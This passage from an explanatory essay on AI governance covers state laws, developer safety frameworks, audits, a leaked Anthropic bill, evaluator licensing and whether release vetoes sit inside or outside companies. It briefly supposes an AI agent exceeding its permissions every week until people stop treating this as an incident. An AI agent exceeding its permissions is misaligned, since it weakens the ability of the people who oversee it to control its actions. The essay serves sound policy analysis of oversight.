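| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Undergo yearly independent audits from 2028 |

Publishing a framework makes it easier to notice when a company departs from it, and California requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But each company still writes its own. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet the California law and a European code of practice. In it, the company says that its older Preparedness Framework will continue to cover practices that go beyond legal requirements, so some of its stricter promises may remain voluntary.

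Incident reports can miss drift, as they do in airlines. If an AI agent exceeds its permissions every week, people may stop considering it an incident. New York's fines are also small. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold.

If developers choose and pay the auditors Illinois requires, the audits will have the main weaknesses of Gujarat's old system. Illinois could reduce this risk by having another firm recheck a random sample of each auditor's findings. An audit of whether a company followed its framework could also miss that the framework itself was too weak.

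### Should evaluators need a licence?

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence and would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

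Licensing could set minimum standards of skill and independence for evaluators, and the government could withdraw the licence of one who approved everything. Without licensing, a developer might hire whichever firm asked the fewest questions. But few people are qualified to do this work, and a slow or expensive licensing process might exclude small non-profits but not large consultancies. Auditors in Gujarat needed certificates and still filed many false reports, so licensing would probably do little unless someone also checked the evaluators' work and stopped developers from picking the most lenient evaluator.

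The bill's rule on blocking models may matter more. The government could stop a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but it places the burden of proof on those who see a danger. NASA's managers did the same before the Challenger launch. The company would often hold the evidence, and a risk can be serious without being imminent. The Navy, by contrast, does not let its submarines submerge until someone has produced evidence that they are safe.

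### Authority inside or outside the company

Internal reviewers know the models best and can act quickly. While METR was studying Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. An outside body that needed eleven weeks for each decision would either delay every release or fall far behind. The main objection to relying on insiders is that they face commercial pressure. In August, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market flotations. Delaying a model at such a time could cost a lot of money, including for staff who own shares.

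Outsiders can be free of that pressure, but they may not know enough to use a veto well. They depend on the company to tell them what to ask for. Even inspectors who have most of the facts can miss the danger, as happened at Davis-Besse. An outside veto could also make managers' responsibility for safety less clear, as NASA's Administrator feared after Columbia.

The Navy's submarine programme suggests a way to combine the two. A company's safety officer could vouch for the evidence on a new model, and an outside body with full access could refuse to accept it. To keep pace with releases, the outsiders would need to work alongside the developers throughout training, as METR's staff have begun to do at Anthropic, and their veto could be limited to a few severe risks, such as large cyberattacks and biological weapons. If an elected official could overrule a refusal, the law could require the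 official to publish the decision and the reasons. No AI developer has tried this arrangement, and it would fail if the outside body could not recruit enough experts.
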